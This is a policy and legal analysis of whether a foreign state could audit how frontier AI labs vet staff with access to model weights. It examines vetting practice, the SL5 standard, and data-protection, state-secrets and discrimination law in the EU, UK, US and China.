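# Why a foreign state cannot audit the vetting of AI lab staff

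## How AI labs vet staff and what a foreign state would want to see

Vetting is how an organisation decides whom to trust with sensitive access. It includes background checks, interviews, a judgement about the findings, and monitoring for as long as the person has access. At companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, some employees can access the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. These companies vet staff because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

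If two states sign an agreement to keep the weights of frontier models safe from theft, each will want evidence that the other is complying. Locks, guards and encryption work mostly against outsiders and do much less to stop an insider, meaning a person with authorised access who could misuse it, by choice or under pressure. The state that wants evidence (the auditing state) will therefore ask the state in which the lab operates (the host state) how it knows that people with such access are reliable.

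Opening the vetting to inspection would answer a foreign state's concerns directly, but host states have strong reasons not to do it. Data-protection law restricts the export of personal records, and discrimination law limits the criteria a lab may use. Governments treat decisions about who may see secrets as their own business. A file listing a trusted engineer's debts and foreign relatives would also be very useful to an intelligence service trying to recruit them. How much each of these reasons matters depends on what the auditing state asks for, and so on what records vetting produces and who holds them.

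### Staff in existing proposals for verification

Several published schemes for checking compliance with AI agreements involve lab staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes, among other measures, that international inspectors interview people who work on AI development, on neutral ground and with guarantees of safety. It rates both these interviews and whistleblower programmes backed by offers of asylum as highly feasible within a year. Under the scheme in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would ask high-risk researchers whether they had done restricted work after the restrictions took effect. Such interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Verification Annex gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear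 sites, also interviews scientists and employees, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the agency as a model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would protect whistleblowers, allow a party to demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another, and have the United States and China each run their own verification effort.

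*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes three "personnel-based" layers of verification: whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence agencies. All three rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. The published credits list 287 OpenAI contributors for GPT-4, 529 contributors for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

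These measures use staff as witnesses who might reveal that their employer or government is cheating. None of them audits vetting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses vetting only as an obstacle, because a state that wanted to break the rules could confine the work to a small group of well-vetted and closely watched people, who would be unlikely to talk.

A treaty that limits what labs build works better if staff will talk to foreign inspectors, while a treaty that protects weights works better if they keep quiet. A treaty with both aims would have to define a narrow subject that staff may discuss. The same paper suggests something like this for interviews, with questions confined to an agreed scope. But these interviews would give the auditing state no information about whether the staff were likely to sell the weights.

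### The steps of vetting

The US government's process is the best public picture of thorough vetting, because the government publishes its standards. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research institute RAND, lists up to six steps: a conditional job offer, a questionnaire (with fingerprints for some posts), an initial screening, a background investigation, adjudication, and enrolment in continuous vetting. A lab that vets privately can follow much the same sequence, but it has poorer sources and the records end up in different places.

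Vetting starts with a questionnaire, the most revealing single document in the process. Applicants for a US security clearance, the government's formal decision that a person may see classified information, have to report close foreign contacts, drug use and certain arrests, including some that never led to a conviction. They have to answer truthfully even when the truth looks bad, since an omission can hurt an applicant more than the fact itself. According to Walsh and colleagues, the people who may see the answers are the employer's security office, the investigator and the adjudicator. A company that runs its own scheme holds the answers itself. Anthropic's privacy notice to applicants and staff, for example, lists background check information among the personal data it describes.

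The next step is to check the person's identity and compare their answers with records held by employers, courts and creditors. A government can also search its own files, including those of its intelligence agencies, but a lab can use only what a private employer may lawfully obtain. An auditing state worries most about people already working for a third country's intelligence service, and the evidence against them is likely to be in the government files that the lab cannot open.

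For the more sensitive posts, investigators then conduct interviews, and may speak to the applicant and people who know the applicant. They record both favourable and unfavourable information but do not decide the case. A few intelligence and law-enforcement agencies add a polygraph test.

In adjudication, someone weighs the findings and grants or refuses access. For US clearances, the adjudicator works for the agency that sponsors the applicant and applies 13 published guidelines, which range from foreign influence and financial trouble to alcohol and the handling of protected information. Very little disqualifies a person automatically. The adjudicator considers the whole person, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and what has changed since. This is fairer to applicants, but it makes decisions harder for outsiders to check because no formula determines the result.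 Walsh and colleagues note that agencies can reach different results on people with similar backgrounds in suitability decisions, the more ordinary judgements about who is fit for government work. A foreign auditor's disagreement with a decision would not show that the decision was a mistake.

Monitoring begins after the decision. The US government runs regular record checks on everyone it has vetted and requires them to report changes in their lives. An employer can also monitor people at work, including which accounts they use, which files they open, and whether they have fallen out with colleagues. The lab holds these logs and personnel records even if a government did the original investigation. Re-screening repeats some of the earlier checks at set intervals, or sooner if the person changes jobs or something looks wrong.

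Labs cannot currently get clearances for everyone with access to the weights. According to another part of the same RAND toolkit, an applicant must need classified information for official duties, and a government agency must sponsor the application and find the applicant eligible. Clearances are also limited to US citizens. A researcher who handles only a company's own weights, which no government has classified, does not meet the first condition. Some lab employees do hold clearances, but for other reasons.

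### The SL5 Standard as a model

The most developed public plan for vetting at AI labs comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from the labs. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest level RAND set out in 2024 for protecting model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as a first draft in March 2026. It is meant to protect against an attacker roughly equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation, with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The draft is a target for 2028 or 2029, so it shows what labs might one day do. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but their companies do not necessarily follow it.

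The standard sorts every position at a lab into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close it comes to the protected models and the systems that guard them. The lab reviews these assignments every year. All five levels use a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire that the US government uses for clearances. The higher levels then add to it:

| Level | What it adds |
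|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access. Baseline checks, a non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. Re-screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Same access agreement and same type of monitoring as SenL-1, for positions one step more sensitive |
| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, duty to give notice of travel, acceptance of the rule that critical operations need two people |
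| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights. Intensive monitoring, special protocols for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company. Re-screening every 13 months |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. When an operation on the weights needs two people's approval, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The standard calls this top level a clearance, although a company grants it without government backing.

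Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme, but acknowledge that it may fall short. The draft's first open question is whether private vetting can suffice for SL5, or whether labs will need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens, or who work in offices abroad, to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy law in states such as California and Illinois allows the monitoring they want. These gaps matter because much of the frontier industry has its headquarters in California and recruits worldwide.

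The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, which contains a later wording of the screening rule, gives labs two options. A lab can enter a formal partnership with the government, which investigates and adjudicates under its existing powers. The Task Force considers this the stronger option, but it depends on the government's willingness and perhaps on new law. Alternatively, the lab can run the SenL scheme itself.

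How much a foreign state could audit depends heavily on whether a lab vets its staff alone or in partnership with its government. A lab that runs its own scheme holds the whole vetting file, including the questionnaire, the findings and the decision, and could in principle show it to someone. Under a partnership, the government may keep the important part. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article from June 2026 or shortly after, favours keeping sensitive counterintelligence findings with the government and giving the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab could then show a foreign inspector only that recommendation, so stronger vetting would leave it with less to disclose.

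The standard also gives some reason to put less weight on vetting. It calls for isolating the network from the outside world and physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a single disloyal custodian could not steal a model in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues say they want two-person approval partly because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. An auditing state might get more assurance from checking the limit on data flow than from reading interview notes. It would still have to worry about two custodians acting together, and about whoever maintains the limit.

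### Practice in late 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI technologies. The agencies' help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies don't have to accept it, and the memorandum doesn't set a standard for the vetting or specify who would keep the findings.

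A week later, on June 12, the US Commerce Department took a much blunter approach and told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. According to Just Security, an employee's access depended on citizenship, however carefully the company had vetted them, until the department lifted the restriction on June 30.

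The companies disclose little about their vetting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting from November. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and it has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. In its filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic warns that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. OpenAI gave a more general statement that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously. It has hired from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its offices have turnstiles and "tented spaces". An outsider cannot tell from any of this which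 employees go through which checks, or how many fail.

Hiring figures provide a little more evidence. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business article on the search for insider-threat specialists, cites counts from the data firm Revelio Labs. They show 33 recruitments for such work at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. One OpenAI advertisement, for a senior investigator, asks for eight years' experience and a US security clearance. Some security officers recommend checking candidates' finances and social media, and even using polygraphs. But Huxiu also reports that security teams have no veto. If that is true at the labs, it is a serious weakness, because the people who assess candidates cannot refuse any of them.

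The rise in hiring also suggests that much of this is recent. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns internally about its security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the shared code store does not contain the model weights and that strict access controls protect its most sensitive work. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

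Public reporting on China covers travel restrictions on AI staff but says almost nothing about how labs such as DeepSeek or Alibaba vet them. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies have needed official approval to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies, even for short trips. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, adds that exit rules in effect since September 15 let officials stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security. China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, key university researchers and heads of state-owned firms.

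Travel approval makes it harder for an engineer to emigrate with what they know or to meet a foreign recruiter in person. It does not stop anyone from copying files at home and, unlike vetting, it does not assess whether the engineer is trustworthy. It does require a list of people, which Bloomberg's sources expect to grow. In the United States, the names of those closest to the weights are held mainly by the companies. In China, the state evidently has at least some of the equivalent names already, so it could answer an American request for them if it wished to.

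### Four levels of disclosure

An auditing state could ask to see the vetting rules, aggregate figures, the vetting files and the staff roster. These differ a lot in what the auditing state would learn from them and what the host state would reveal by sharing them.

The rules are the written standards for which positions need which checks, what counts against a person, and how often staff are re-screened. An auditing state could use them to judge whether the system would catch the right people if the lab followed it. For example, if the rules required no interviews for people who can copy the weights, the state would know something was wrong without seeing any names. The SL5 draft and the 13 US guidelines are already public, so disclosure is clearly possible, at least for general rules. But a lab may not follow its rules, even if they are excellent.

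Aggregate figures are counts and rates for the staff as a group, without names. They help show whether a lab follows its rules. If a lab has 40 custodians and must re-screen each of them every 13 months, it should complete about 37 re-screenings a year. A lab that reports 12 is behind, but a foreign state can't tell from the figure alone whether a lab that reports 37 is on schedule or lying.

Only a vetting file, the full record on one person, would show whether the lab or the government judged that person sensibly. Figures might show that adjudicators refused 3 per cent of candidates, but an auditor would have to read the files to learn whether they refused the right people. Even then, if the auditor disagreed with a decision, that might be only an honest difference of opinion.

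The roster is the list of named people who hold a given level of access. It is much shorter than a set of vetting files, which don't show who these people are or whether the lab has vetted everyone with access. An auditing state could use the names to look for anyone the lab had skipped. It could also compare them with its own intelligence, and perhaps recognise a security risk that the host state had missed. Some companies already share such lists with their customers. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 Standard builds, calls for outside developers of sensitive systems to give their customers the names of everyone authorised to work on those systems, so that the customers can confirm the screening. Sharing a roster with a foreign state carries a further risk, because the state might try to recruit the people on it as spies, which those customers would not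 normally do.

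## Data-protection limits on sending vetting records abroad

A foreign state could judge individual vetting decisions only by reading the vetting files, which are also the records that privacy law protects most closely. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to keep frontier model weights safe. China, as the auditing state, asks an American lab for the vetting files of all 60 people who have access to its weights. Forty of them work in California, 12 in London and 8 in Dublin. The United States then makes the same request of a lab in Hangzhou. The agreement doesn't cover personal records, so the lawyers at both labs must rely on existing law alone.

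### The files in Dublin and London

The eight Dublin files fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 prohibits the use of especially sensitive data except on listed grounds. An older EU list of such data covered racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sex life. IAPP's *CJEU limits transfer of sensitive personal data outside EU* explains that the GDPR added genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. A thorough vetting file contains a lot of sensitive data. Fingerprints are biometric data, an answer about psychiatric treatment is health data, and a list of relatives abroad may reveal ethnic origin. In a 2022 case about the declarations of interests that some Lithuanians in public posts must file, the EU's Court of Justice held that even a partner's name can be sensitive data, because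 it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. Under Article 10, a private company may use criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it.

A lab may have good grounds to hold such data for its own vetting, but sending them to a foreign state is a new use that needs its own justification. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out a two-step test for this in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). The lab first needs a legal basis for the disclosure under Article 6. It then needs a ground for sending the data out of the EU under the transfer rules that begin at Article 44.

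China's request fails at the first step. It creates no legal duty in Ireland, and the Board states that a foreign authority's request is not in itself a legal basis for disclosure. The Board also rejects the argument that disclosure is necessary for a contract with the employee. A company can sometimes rely on its own "legitimate interests", but the Board accepts this for foreign authorities' requests only in exceptional circumstances, and only after the company's interests have been weighed against the employee's.

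The EU's transfer rules would also make it hard for the lab to send vetting files to China. The simplest legal ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough, but China does not have one. The lab could offer safeguards such as a standard contract, but it would have to show that the files would have essentially the same protection in China as in the EU. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed. Article 49 of the GDPR allows a few exceptions, including one for important reasons of public interest, but the European Data Protection Board interprets them narrowly and mainly for occasional transfers. An annual audit would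 not count as occasional, though a single request for eight files might.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a judgment or administrative decision from outside the EU is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. The European Data Protection Board applies this rule to any official request from a foreign authority, whatever the authority calls it, and to every way of making the data accessible. The rule would therefore still apply if Chinese inspectors could read the files in a supervised room in Dublin but not copy them.

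Asking the eight employees for consent would not help much. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and people who could lose their access or their job by refusing are not really free to refuse. They can also withdraw consent later, so any one of them could halt the audit of their own file. The Board considers consent usually inappropriate where the data are used to exercise official powers. A vetting file may also name people other than the employee who have not consented, such as a former spouse, a brother in Shenzhen or a referee who spoke candidly.

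China might ask Washington to request the files from the lab's California headquarters, which would then ask the Dublin office for them. In the Board's view, Article 48 does not apply when a government asks a parent company on its own territory for data and the parent requests it from its EU subsidiary. Sending the files from Dublin to California is still a transfer, though, and has to pass both steps. An adequacy decision covers American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, so the files might lawfully reach California. They could not simply go on to Beijing, because the GDPR's transfer rules also cover onward transfers.

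The GDPR may not cover vetting files that a government holds, because it does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Board notes that authorities usually exchange national-security data among themselves, and that the regulation does not cover such exchanges. If the Irish government had investigated the eight people itself, the GDPR might not stop it from sending its findings to Beijing, although Irish law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. This exemption does not extend to companies. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a state makes telecoms firms hand data to its intelligence services. By the same reasoning, EU law would govern the lab's handover of its own files to the Irish government, even if it did not govern what the government did with them next.

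British law is more flexible about the 12 files in London. They fall under the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It retains the rules on sensitive data and criminal records but drops Article 48. Under a 2025 act, a foreign country's protection must be "not materially lower" than Britain's, a looser test than the EU's. The Data Protection Act 2018 also lifts the transfer rules where national security requires it, and a minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence of the need. The government would have to argue that giving files on British lab staff to Chinese inspectors protects national security. That argument would seem less odd if China's own compliance depended on the inspections.

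### The files in California

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the limits depend largely on who did the vetting. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing their records on US citizens and permanent residents without the person's written consent, unless an exception applies. The most useful exception here is for "routine use", a disclosure compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must announce the use in advance and give the public 30 days to comment. There is a precedent, since the Defense Department has long published a routine use for disclosures to foreign authorities under international agreements. But an employee could argue in court that a foreign audit has little to do with the purpose of vetting. The Act generally does not protect researchers on work visas, and frontier labs employ many of them.

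If the lab vetted the 40 people itself, state law matters more. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written authorisation, and let the employee request a copy. The Act also lists the purposes for which the firm may supply a report, and a treaty audit is not one of them. But ICRAA has no rule against exporting a file the lab already holds. The greater legal risk for a lab that volunteered its files would be a privacy lawsuit, since California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the state.

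ICRAA affects an audit mainly by influencing what gets into the file. The Act allows companies to check employees for foreign influence, but it gives the employee a right to a copy of the report when an outside firm prepares it. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies defend themselves against espionage, complained in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) that the Act in effect prevents these checks, because nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. That overstates the Act's effect, since a lab could assign the most delicate work to its own analysts, and Lyons gives no count of the checks that companies have abandoned. Still, it is plausible that a firm would hesitate to write down a suspicion that the suspect could then read.

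Lyons wants Congress to override the Act so that technology companies can run these checks. Just Security suggests a narrower override, limited to the procedural requirements and to defined sensitive AI roles. Until Congress passes something like this, labs have a reason to leave counterintelligence doubts out of their files or let the government hold them. Even if Chinese inspectors obtained all 40 files, the most important information might be missing from each.

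### The bulk-data rule

A US Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR Part 202, seems to fit this case exactly. Since April 8, 2025, it has restricted deals that give "countries of concern" access to Americans' sensitive data. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a university compliance page, lists the six countries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The regulation still appeared in the official online code, eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, in July 2026.

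Yet the rule would not stop the 60 files from going to Beijing. It applies mainly to "bulk" data, and the text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) sets these thresholds for any 12-month period:

| Type of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other data from large-scale biological analysis, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
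| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location data | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

When a set of data mixes several types, the lowest applicable threshold applies to the whole set. Sixty people are still too few to reach it, even in the unlikely event that the files contain DNA. Sending updates on the same people would not change this, because the thresholds are based on the number of people, not documents. But if China asked for the files of several thousand employees, including fingerprints, the set would exceed the biometric threshold. Removing the names would not help, because the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

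The rule sets no minimum for "government-related data", which includes sensitive data that a party to the deal markets as linked to current or recent employees or contractors of the US government. Labs recruit from the intelligence agencies, so a few of the 60 might qualify. Whether the rule covers their files as government-related data depends largely on how the lab describes them. In one of the rule's examples, a company's data are covered because it tells a buyer that they concern the members of a named organisation, which admits only current and former members of the military and their families.

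But the rule covers only certain commercial relationships, namely data brokerage and vendor, employment or investment agreements. Data brokerage means a sale, a licence or a similar commercial transaction. In another of the rule's examples, an American researcher shares genetic data with a co-author in a country of concern. This is not brokerage if the researcher receives nothing of value in return, but it is if a university in that country gives the researcher a grant that requires the sharing. A lab that hands over vetting files without payment, because two governments have agreed on an audit, resembles the unpaid researcher.

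Even if the rule did apply, it exempts the official business of the US government and transactions under international agreements to which the United States is a party. The rule names several agreements with China as examples, including those on mutual legal assistance in criminal matters (2000) and customs (1999). An American negotiator therefore could not truthfully tell Beijing that the rule makes sharing the files impossible.

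### The request to the Chinese lab

The lab in Hangzhou has a simpler legal position, because whether it can send records abroad depends almost entirely on the state's approval. Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law forbids companies to give personal information stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies the same rule to data of any kind. A company that violates Article 36 risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million and a suspension of business if the consequences are serious.

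The lab's lawyers might say that these two articles do not cover American inspectors checking compliance with a weights treaty, who are arguably neither judicial nor law-enforcement officers. Even then, the Personal Information Protection Law's general export rules would in most cases require a security assessment, a certification or a standard contract, and usually the separate consent of each person. A company that relied on the lawyers' reading and sent files to the US government without asking anyone would be taking a considerable risk.

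China's state-secrets law is harsher than its data-protection law. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and foreign affairs. It requires organisations to vet people whose posts involve secrets, and those people need approval to travel abroad. If the authorities apply these rules to the custodians of a lab's model weights, the vetting records may themselves be secret. Passing state secrets to foreigners without authority is punishable by up to life imprisonment, or by death if the harm is especially grave. Outsiders cannot easily tell in advance what is secret, and China's government can decide that a file is secret after the United States has asked for it.

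All these restrictions protect the state's control over information, and the state can lift them. In 2022, for example, Beijing agreed to let American inspectors see the working papers of Chinese audit firms. If the Chinese lab refused to send its vetting records abroad, that would therefore be its government's decision.

### Whether a treaty would supply the missing permission

The two states could write permission to send the records into their agreement, and most of the laws above allow this. Article 48 of the GDPR explicitly refers to international agreements, and the European Data Protection Board accepts that an agreement can supply both the legal basis for a disclosure and the ground for the transfer. China's Personal Information Protection Law also lets exporters follow the conditions in a treaty that China has joined.

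The treaty's wording would need care, because a treaty that only provides for cooperation between governments does not let a foreign authority send requests directly to a company. Where only that kind of treaty exists, the Board tells companies to refer the foreign authority to their own government. The Board knows of few agreements that allow direct requests. Its one example, a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, was not yet in force when the Board adopted the guidelines in June 2025.

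In the United States, a treaty or an act of Congress would override ICRAA, because federal law prevails over state law. An act would be safer, since American courts do not apply every treaty directly. Congress could also authorise disclosures that the Privacy Act now forbids. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates, but Parliament can pass any law it likes. A British court could declare the resulting statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute would remain in force.

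The US Constitution might limit the sending of vetting records abroad even under a treaty, because a treaty cannot override it. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract employees at a space laboratory in California objected to government background checks that asked about drug treatment and sent open-ended questions to their referees. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, and upheld the checks partly because the Privacy Act restricts what the government may do with the answers. Sending such answers to a foreign government under a treaty would remove a protection the Court relied on. Employees who challenged the treaty might still lose, since the Court has never confirmed that this privacy right exists.

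### How the EU's highest court tested a treaty

The answer is clearer in the EU, because the Court of Justice has examined a treaty of this kind. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement on passenger records, the data that airlines collect when people book flights. Airlines would send Canada the records of everyone flying there from the EU, and Canada would search them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The European Parliament asked the Court whether the agreement was lawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) held that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted.

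Part of the opinion supports the view that a treaty can cure the legal gap. Parliament had argued that a treaty is not "law" in the sense of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires either consent or a legal basis for the use of personal data. The Court disagreed, because such a treaty needs Parliament's approval much as a statute does. It also accepted that public security can justify even serious intrusions on privacy. Canada's border agency reported that the records had contributed to 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year, and the Court considered this good enough evidence that the transfers served their purpose.

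The EU's Court of Justice has held that a treaty must be entirely compatible with the EU's constitutional principles, and that data sent abroad must keep a level of protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. Several provisions of a proposed agreement with Canada on passenger records failed to meet these requirements, and a treaty on vetting files would face the same objections.

One of the Court's objections was that the agreement described some of the data too vaguely. The agreement listed 19 headings of data, and the Court faulted the one on frequent-flyer benefits because it ended in "etc." It also rejected a heading for general remarks, because airline staff could enter anything there, including information unrelated to security. Much of a vetting file consists of similar remarks, such as an investigator's notes from a conversation with an applicant's former flatmate, and a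 treaty cannot specify in advance what those notes will contain.

The Court was stricter still about sensitive data. Transferring data on ethnic origin, beliefs or health, for example, would need a "precise and particularly solid justification", and fighting terrorism and serious crime was not enough. The judges worried that officials would treat a characteristic as suspicious regardless of what the person had done. A drafter could reply that vetting looks at individual conduct, and that a custodian's untreated addiction bears on that person's reliability. The distinction is reasonable, and the Court has not ruled on it. But the whole purpose of a weights treaty is security, and the drafter would have to find a justification beyond security in general.

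The reasoning on consent applies almost unchanged to vetting records. Passengers gave their details to book a flight, so their agreement did not cover security checks by Canada. Similarly, a lab employee who fills in a questionnaire to get a job has not agreed to an audit by China.

Under the Charter, no public interest can justify a measure that destroys the essence of a right. The passenger agreement passed this test because booking records reveal only the parts of private life connected with air travel. Vetting is meant to cover much more, including a person's money, health, family, friendships and past mistakes. The Court might find that handing all of it to a foreign government destroys the essence of the right to privacy, in which case no public interest could justify the transfer.

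Sending the vetting records would be easier to justify as proportionate than the Canadian transfer. China would receive eight Dublin files on people who chose an unusually sensitive job, whereas Canada would have received data on millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything. An audit also need not lead to any decision about the people in the files. But the files would still contain imprecise interview notes and sensitive health data.

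The treaty would also need safeguards. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 84/17* (2017), the revised agreement with Canada had to provide for an independent supervisory authority and limit the sharing of data with other countries. Canada also had to notify passengers individually if it used their records after they had arrived. Lyons's complaint would apply even more strongly to a duty to notify, because the auditing state would have to tell a suspected spy that it had been using their file. The European Data Protection Board adds that people must be able to enforce their rights and obtain independent redress. Canada had to renegotiate, which took years, even though it has an independent privacy commissioner. It is hard to see which Chinese institution could give a Dublin engineer independent redress against China's security services.

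### Which bars a ratified agreement would remove

If "absolute" means that the governments could not remove a bar even by ratifying an agreement and changing their ordinary laws, very few of these bars are absolute:

| Law | Effect on the request today | After ratification |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 48 and the transfer rules | Block the Dublin files | Satisfied, if the agreement specifies the data and contains the safeguards |
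| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Protects the Dublin files | Still bars most sensitive data and open-ended notes |
| UK GDPR | Blocks the London files unless ministers invoke national security | Parliament can remove the bar |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | Blocks government files on citizens and permanent residents, unless an exception applies | Congress can remove the bar |
| ICRAA | Does not forbid the export, but may keep doubts out of the file | Congress can override it |
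| Bulk-data rule | Does not reach 60 files handed over without payment | Exempts transfers under the agreement |
| Chinese data laws | Block the Hangzhou files without official approval | Beijing can approve |
| Chinese state-secrets law | Blocks any file that the state treats as secret | Beijing can authorise disclosure, or classify more |

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is the only firm barrier, and the member states could change even that by revising the EU treaties if all 27 agreed. Ireland might also try to send government-held files under its own national-security powers, outside EU law. Otherwise, a treaty could lawfully require Ireland to send at most a shortened version of each file, limited to a fixed list of entries such as the dates and types of the checks and the outcome. An auditor could tell from these entries whether the lab had followed its procedure, but could not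 judge the decision itself, because the interview notes and most of the personal history would be missing.

EU data-protection law makes it hard for the two sides to exchange equally complete vetting files. The Chinese government could order a Chinese lab to hand over complete files, and Chinese courts would probably not stop it. An American lab with an office in Dublin could not promise complete files on its staff there, even if the United States had ratified a treaty requiring them. The two sides could accept less detailed files for all staff, or the lab could move all access to its weights out of the EU.

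## Discrimination law and screening by national origin

Evidence that a lab vets its staff can expose the lab to discrimination claims at home, even if the records never go abroad. Suppose China, as the auditing state, wants proof that none of the American lab's 60 custodians works for a third country. The lab gives nine of them an extra interview about foreign ties because they were born in Russia or Iran. The interview log would show an auditor that the lab had looked for foreign influence. If one of the nine later lost access to the weights, the log would also help that person prove unlawful discrimination.

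The lab could stop the interviews, but then it would have nothing to show the auditor. It could instead interview all 60, which would cost more but remove most of the legal risk. How much the lab must change depends on whether it selects people by national origin, citizenship or conduct, because the law treats these criteria very differently.

### Origin and citizenship in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under the U.S. Code, an employee need only show that origin was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if the employer had other reasons. A lab that denied an engineer access partly for large debts and partly for an Iranian birthplace would have broken the law, though a court could award little if the debts alone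 would have led to the same result. Title VII also forbids employers to set different pass marks by origin on employment tests. If a lab's risk score counted as such a test, the lab could not apply a stricter threshold to Russian-born staff.

The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (1973) that Title VII does not forbid employers to require citizenship. A clothing company in San Antonio had refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in the United States, because it employed only US citizens. The Court interpreted "national origin" to mean the country a person or their ancestors came from. Congress had long kept non-citizens out of federal jobs, and the Court doubted that Congress meant to forbid private employers to do the same. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that a citizenship rule always favours people born in the United States because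 they are citizens from birth.

Under the ruling, a citizenship rule is still unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. The company's hiring record helped its defence, because more than 96 per cent of its San Antonio staff had Mexican ancestry and it hired a citizen with a Spanish surname instead of Espinoza. A lab that gave British and Canadian citizens access to its weights but refused all Chinese citizens would find this defence much harder to make.

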